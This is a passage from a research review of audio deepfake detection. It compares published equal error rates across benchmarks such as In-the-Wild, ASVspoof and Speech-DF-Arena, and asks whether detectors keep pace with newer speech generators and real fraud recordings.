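| 2015 and 2019 | 10.93% | 35.33% | 14.32% | 17.10% |
| 2024 | 2.50% | 21.68% | 1.46% | 11.74% |
| 2015 and 2024 | 2.01% | 25.88% | 2.79% | 11.03% |
| All three | 3.06% | 25.09% | 5.44% | 11.74% |

Adding the 2015 data to the 2019 data did not reduce the error on In-the-Wild, as one would expect if the problem was VCTK, the source of both. Switching to the 2024 data cut the error by three-quarters. That set has eight generation methods, only slightly more than the six in the 2019 training data, but its real speech comes from 400 people using their own microphones. Its generators are also newer, so the real speech may not explain the whole improvement. On Codecfake, no combination of training data brought the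 error below 21%.

Other groups have not matched the 2.50%. With XLS-R and the same 2024 training data, Dao and colleagues got between 3.96% and 8.72%, depending on the classifier, and Yi and colleagues got 17.20%. This sevenfold spread means that the classifier, how clips are altered during training and when training stops can matter as much as the dataset. Yi and colleagues also got better results from training on 10% or 20% of the 2024 clips than on all of them, which they attributed to overfitting.

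Pre-trained speech models had already greatly lowered the error without any new fakes in the training data. Huang and colleagues got 7.50% from a detector that learned to spot fakes only from the 2019 data. Pre-training on other media seems less useful. *Unraveling Hidden Representations* (2025), which used ImageBind, a general model for images, sound and other media, reports 34.35% with the same detection training data.

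| Work | Training data for detection | In-the-Wild EER |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2022 | 2019 | 33.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2019 | 10.68% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2019 | 7.50% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2015 and 2024 | 2.01% |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues | AUDETER, with altered copies of clips | 1.87% |
| Dao and colleagues | Four datasets | 1.21% |
| Huang and colleagues | Weighted mixture of datasets | 1.16% |

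The EER for AUDETER is 1.87% here, rather than the 4.17% in the earlier comparison, because the detector also trained on distorted copies of AUDETER's clips, a common way to make detectors less sensitive to recording conditions. RawNet2, which has no pre-training, still had an EER of 27.13% after training on AUDETER. New data and a pre-trained speech model each help, but the errors near 1% and 2% needed both. The amount of data seems to matter less, since a version of Huang and colleagues' mixture with only 40 hours of audio, chosen for variety, reached 1.63%.

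### In-the-Wild as a benchmark

An EER near 1% on In-the-Wild is weaker evidence that a detector works on real-world fakes than it would have been in 2022. The fakes are at least four years old, are in English, and imitate famous people. Their publishers also labelled them as fakes, so the creators had less reason than someone trying to deceive a listener to choose the most convincing of several attempts or hide flaws behind noise and phone compression. The 11,816 fake clips come from only 219 files, so they vary much less than clips from 11,816 separate files would. Nobody recorded which generators made them, so researchers can't check whether a training set includes fakes from the same generators.

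Researchers have also begun to use the dataset for more than a final test. Fraunhofer AISEC, the German institute behind the dataset, distributes it through the page *in the wild* and recommends it there for evaluating detectors. Dao and colleagues used it as their validation set, the data used to guide choices during training, so their 1.21% comes from a detector selected partly for doing well on these clips. The AUDETER comparison of real speech and generators gives the best EER for each setup, which also tends to make the results look better. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) divides the dataset's speakers into training, validation and test groups, which is a sound way to test a detector on new voices but no longer tests it on an unfamiliar dataset.

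Several of the detectors with the lowest error rates on In-the-Wild had higher error rates on other test sets. When Dao and colleagues added a multilingual set of fakes to the 2024 training data, their detector's EER fell from 3.96% to 2.02% on In-the-Wild but rose from 4.73% to 12.37% on the 2024 ASVspoof test. Errors rose only on compressed audio and fell on uncompressed clips. Huang and colleagues' best detector had an EER of 1.16% on In-the-Wild and 13.91% on CFAD, a Chinese test set.

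In the clearest case, training on AUDETER lowered one detector's EER on In-the-Wild from 7.46% to 1.87% but raised it on DFADD from 7.54% to 22.80%. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to speech generators that leave unusually strong traces, which the detector learns at the expense of subtler ones. They retrained the version of the detector that uses the AASIST classifier, leaving out speech from the two most harmful generators until a second stage and penalising the detector for forgetting what it had learned in the first. Its EER on DFADD fell from 27.68% to 6.27%. Its EER on In-the-Wild rose slightly, from 2.03% to 2.31%, so choosing between the two versions by In-the-Wild EER would mean picking the one that does far worse on DFADD.

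## Whether detectors keep pace with newer speech generators

Detectors now reach error rates of 1% to 2% on generators that their training data cover well. On text-to-speech systems from 2024 and 2025 that are new to the detector, published equal error rates (EERs) range from 7% to 36%. For recent fakes collected from social media, the lowest published EER is about 10%. The higher figures are more relevant to a bank or video platform, because it cannot choose which generator an attacker will use.

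### Generators that the training data cover

Speech-DF-Arena is a public leaderboard that scores detectors on 14 existing test sets, including the ASVspoof tests of 2019, 2021 and 2024, In-the-Wild, Codecfake and DFADD. It ranks detectors by pooled EER, which is calculated on the merged scores from all 14 sets. Pooling applies one threshold to every set, so it penalises a detector whose scores shift from one source to the next. A plain average of the 14 EERs would hide those shifts because each set would have its own ideal threshold. The commercial detector Whispeak has an average EER of 3.05% but a pooled EER of 8.06%.

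Larger test sets carry more weight in the pooled figure. The full 2024 ASVspoof test has about 680,000 clips, over 20 times as many as In-the-Wild. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes single EERs because they give more weight to generators with more samples.

Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes the detector with the lowest pooled EER, 1.454%. Three commercial systems follow at 1.59%, 2.10% and 2.32%, and the best openly licensed detector has 9.52%. Teffic-Audio has a conventional design, with a small classifier on top of a pre-trained speech model. The team trained it only on public data, using 14 collections of fake speech and five of real speech, and measured how much each training step contributed.

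| Training | Pooled EER | EER, 2024 ASVspoof test |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-speech collections, merged | 7.16% | 19.65% |
| Equal shares for each generator and source | 6.46% | 17.84% |
| Nearly two million more real clips | 5.44% | 13.63% |
| RawBoost, a common set of simulated distortions | 5.90% | 17.81% |
| A much wider set of distortions instead | 1.45% | 1.41% |

The merged collections already held fakes from well over 100 generators, yet the pooled error was above 7%. Most of the improvement came from distorting the training clips with noise, echo, phone filters, lost packets and compression. The compression methods included MP3, Opus, Speex and the neural codec Encodec, all of which the ASVspoof organisers had applied to clips in the 2024 test. Wang and colleagues report that Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, was the most difficult for the 2024 teams. Some of the fall in error from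 17.81% to 1.41% must therefore come from training on the kinds of compression used in the test.

The training data also overlap with the benchmark. Ten of the 14 test sets come from collections that Amphion Team used for training, as the team acknowledges, though many of the tests contain attacks that the training portions lack. Overlap cannot fully explain the team's low EERs, because they were also low on the other four sets: 2.04% and 0.26% on the two 2021 ASVspoof tasks, 1.32% on In-the-Wild and 0.25% on SONAR, a 2024 collection. SSL-AASIST, trained on the 2019 data, has an EER of 46.12% on SONAR. But the training data include collections from 2025, while none of the 14 test sets is newer than 2024, so the leaderboard tests a 2026 detector on generators that are at least two years old.

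The same is true of a result from October 2026. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average EER of 1.51% on three test sets from 2019 to 2022. The detector is based on the speech recogniser Whisper and was trained on English and Chinese fakes from more than 40 generation methods. Its EERs were 3.91% to 5.65% on clips in five other languages, which came from one of the collections used in training.

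### Generators that are new to the detector

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech per speaker. A speaker verifier accepted the clones in 43% to 83% of attempts, depending on the cloning system. They then trained a detector, XLS-R with the AASIST classifier, on 30 of the speakers and tested it on others.

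| Test | EER |
|---|---|
| New speakers, same three generators | 0.83% |
| Eight other text-to-speech systems | 24.84% |
| ASVspoof 2021 logical access | 3.48% |
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake | 4.59% |

The test with eight other systems has only 326 clips, 157 real and 169 fake. This gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap. A more serious doubt is that all the real speech in training came from one collection, and the paper's main text does not give the source of the 157 real clips. If they came from elsewhere, the detector may have made some of its errors by rejecting real recordings that were unfamiliar. Background noise alone raised this detector's EER on familiar generators from 0.83% to 16.24%.

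The 2021 results make it less likely that unfamiliarity explains the whole rise. The detector had trained on Mandarin and three generators, yet its EER was under 5% on the 2021 deepfake task, which consists of English speech from over 100 other generators. Something about the eight recent systems, or about that small test, made detection harder. After listening to the errors, Hong and colleagues blame diffusion-based systems, whose rhythm and breathing sound more natural.

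In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) used three recent systems to generate speech from 4,000 lines of everyday dialogue each. Dia2 is built for conversation and starts generating audio before it receives the whole sentence, Maya1 is built on a large language model, and MeloTTS is small and fast. The distance in the table measures how much the fakes differ from real recordings in the internal features of XLS-R.

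| Generator | Distance from real speech | XLS-R with SLS | SSL-AASIST | Whisper detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dia2 | 151.61 | 7.07% | 9.18% | 27.20% |
| Maya1 | 140.73 | 17.60% | 19.57% | 35.95% |
| MeloTTS | 118.34 | 27.10% | 23.25% | 17.05% |

At a threshold that let only 1% of the MeloTTS fakes through, the SLS detector rejected 85.3% of real speech. No detector was best on all three generators. The Whisper detector did best on MeloTTS, where the SLS detector was weak, and worst where the language model was involved.

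These figures need some caution because the paper does not describe the real speech used to calculate the EERs, and its authors work for UncovAI, which sells a detector. For that detector they report only F1 scores, which depend on the chosen threshold. The scores are 0.985 to 0.999, compared with 0.64 to 0.93 for the other three detectors. Without knowing what the company's detector was trained on, a reader can't tell whether it can detect speech from new generators or was trained on speech from these ones.

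Performance also dropped in a larger comparison, *Perturbed Public Voices (P2V)* (Gao, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 detectors on cloned voices of public figures made with systems from 2020 to 2025. Detectors trained on existing datasets lost 43% of their performance, measured by an average of several metrics rather than the EER. The clips also contained background noise and deliberate interference, so newer generators alone do not account for the 43% drop.

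### Fakes from real incidents

Fakes made to deceive people differ from laboratory fakes in more than the generator. A fraudster on a phone call chooses the best of several attempts, then plays it through a loudspeaker or feeds it straight into the line. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) points out that each step on the way to the listener distorts the signal further.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* gathered 56.5 hours of audio that circulated in 2024, from social media and from users of a detection service. According to Singh and colleagues, the area under the curve (AUC) of audio detectors fell by about 50% compared with earlier benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An AUC cannot be converted into an EER without the full set of scores, but a fall of that size from a nearly perfect AUC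 would leave a detector close to guessing.

*Unmasking real-world audio deepfakes* (Combei, Stan and colleagues, 2025) reports EERs on AI4T, a collection of 196 fake and 192 real videos in eight languages, mostly political disinformation, financial scams and entertainment from the previous two years. Fact-checking journalists identified some of the fakes, and the rest carried labels. The team cut the audio into ten-second clips and tested a simple classifier on top of a large version of XLS-R, changing only the training data.

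| Training data | In-the-Wild | AI4T |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 3.41% | 27.43% |
| Seven datasets | 2.90% | 29.03% |
| Best three of the seven for AI4T | 3.07% | 13.32% |
| Seven datasets, 80% of clips discarded | 1.70% | 12.43% |
| The same, with distortions added | 1.9% | 10.2% |

The first row shows that In-the-Wild is now a dated test. A detector trained only on studio recordings from 2019 made few errors on it but failed on more than a quarter of the newer clips. Adding all the available data did not help. The detector improved only after Combei and colleagues discarded most of that data, including the most ambiguous and the easiest clips. They suspect that a dataset's age matters, since two of the three best datasets are among the more recent ones.

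The error rate would probably be higher than 10.2% on a new dataset. The team tried every combination of the seven datasets and several ways of discarding clips, then chose the ones with the lowest error on In-the-Wild and AI4T, the same data used to test them.

Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, studied scam advertisements using 352 verified fraudulent videos and 590 real clips. Detectors trained on standard benchmarks performed badly on this material. Adding noise and compression to the training data helped only modestly, whereas training on actual fraud recordings helped a great deal, even though the test speakers were different people. A summary from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County gives the order of these results but no error rates, so they cannot be compared with the 10.2%. The modest gain from distortions contrasts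 with Teffic-Audio's leaderboard result, where distortions accounted for most of the improvement.

### Harder or only different

Müller and colleagues trained detectors on In-the-Wild itself and found that its fakes were different rather than harder to detect. They found the same for the 2021 deepfake task, where EERs rose by 14 to 27 points across four detectors and added difficulty accounted for at most 1.7 points of the rise. They concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

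Their newest test set dates from 2022, but much of the 2026 evidence supports them. When Hong and colleagues trained and tested on the same three cloning systems, even RawNet2, an old design without pre-training, had an EER of only 2.14%. On the leaderboard, SSL-AASIST has an EER of 43.37% on Codecfake and 11.93% on DFADD, while Teffic-Audio, which was trained on both collections, has 0.75% and 0.00%. Teffic-Audio still does poorly on one part of a 2022 Chinese challenge, with an EER of 7.03%, but the fakes there are old.

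Neither Hong and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues trained a detector on the newest generators that caused these errors, so it is unknown how much of the 24.84%, or of the errors on Maya1 and MeloTTS, would remain after such training.

Newer speech generators are not consistently harder to detect. In the 2021 deepfake task, Yamagishi and colleagues found higher EERs for fakes made with neural vocoders than for those made with older ones. In the closed condition of the 2024 round, by contrast, the hardest attack was MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech, and the easiest were two recent voice-cloning systems. In the open condition, where most teams used pre-trained models, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks and YourTTS, a neural cloning system, was the hardest. The measure was minDCF rather than the EER, and YourTTS scored 0.33.

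A likely explanation for MaryTTS is that its fragments are real speech, so a detector that has learned the traces of neural waveform generation finds few of them. Pre-trained models presumably detect the joins between fragments. Only the detectors changed between the two conditions, so how hard an attack is to detect depends on the detector as well as the generator.

The distances that Singh and colleagues measured fit this view. Across all three generators, both detectors based on XLS-R did worse the closer a generator's speech was to real speech in XLS-R's features. The order was different for the Whisper detector, which uses other features. Three generators are too few to establish a rule, but *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) similarly concludes from an audit of video, image and audio benchmarks that the distance between real and fake data in a general-purpose model's features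 can explain how hard a generator is to detect. If so, better generators could become harder to detect with a given pre-trained model, and the split by Müller and colleagues would show this only when retraining stopped working.

### Whether the gap is closing

The discouraging results come mostly from detectors that are no longer the best. Singh and colleagues tested three designs whose public versions have pooled EERs of 16.08%, 19.61% and 23.55% on Speech-DF-Arena, each more than ten times that of Teffic-Audio. Combei and colleagues used a frozen speech model and a very simple classifier. Commercial systems also seem to be well ahead of public ones. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* describes a benchmark in which Resemble AI's detector was right 98.05% of the time and four open-source models were right less than two-thirds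 of the time. Teffic-Audio's low errors on the four test sets outside its training collections suggest that broad training helps it detect speech from some generators it was not trained on. A detector like Teffic-Audio might do much better on Dia2 or Maya1, though Amphion Team did not test it on either.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won’t Generalize* (2025) argues that training data can never cover every condition, because new conditions keep appearing and the small differences between real and synthetic speech vary from one to the next. A detector therefore has little to learn that would still hold for the next generator. Hong and colleagues add that new generator designs appear monthly, while retraining a deployed detector takes months or years.

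King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, also regards unseen generators as the hardest problem. King's assessment is dated November 2026, but it was written in May 2025 and has had only minor changes since. King judges synthetic speech "not yet undetectable" and considers it an open question whether it will become so. Detectors mostly pick up low-level traces in the waveform, and King expects people to build generators that hide these traces. An entirely new generator may not be necessary to evade detection. King cites 2024 work by Ge, Wang and others in which some detectors failed on a familiar system after small changes, such as a different random seed.

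King also expects neural codecs to spread to ordinary internet calls, which would make their traces useless as a sign of fake speech. Benchmarks already differ in how they label real speech that has passed through a neural codec. Codecfake counts it as fake, while the 2024 ASVspoof test passes some of its real speech through Encodec and still counts it as real.

Retraining appears to let detectors catch up with generators whose output researchers can collect, but attackers can use generators whose output researchers have not collected. The useful measure is therefore how long after a generator's release its output enters the training data. An EER on a fixed test set does not measure this delay.

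Detectors' similar designs add to the risk. Combei and colleagues call the best detectors "in essence similar" because they all rely on features from self-supervised speech models. In 2024, each of the top five open-condition entries used a version of one such model, either wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers and defenders will probably build on the same public data and models. A generator whose output resembles real speech in the features of one of these models could then get past many detectors at once. YourTTS may be an early case, as its 0.33 is the median for the better half of all open-condition entries.
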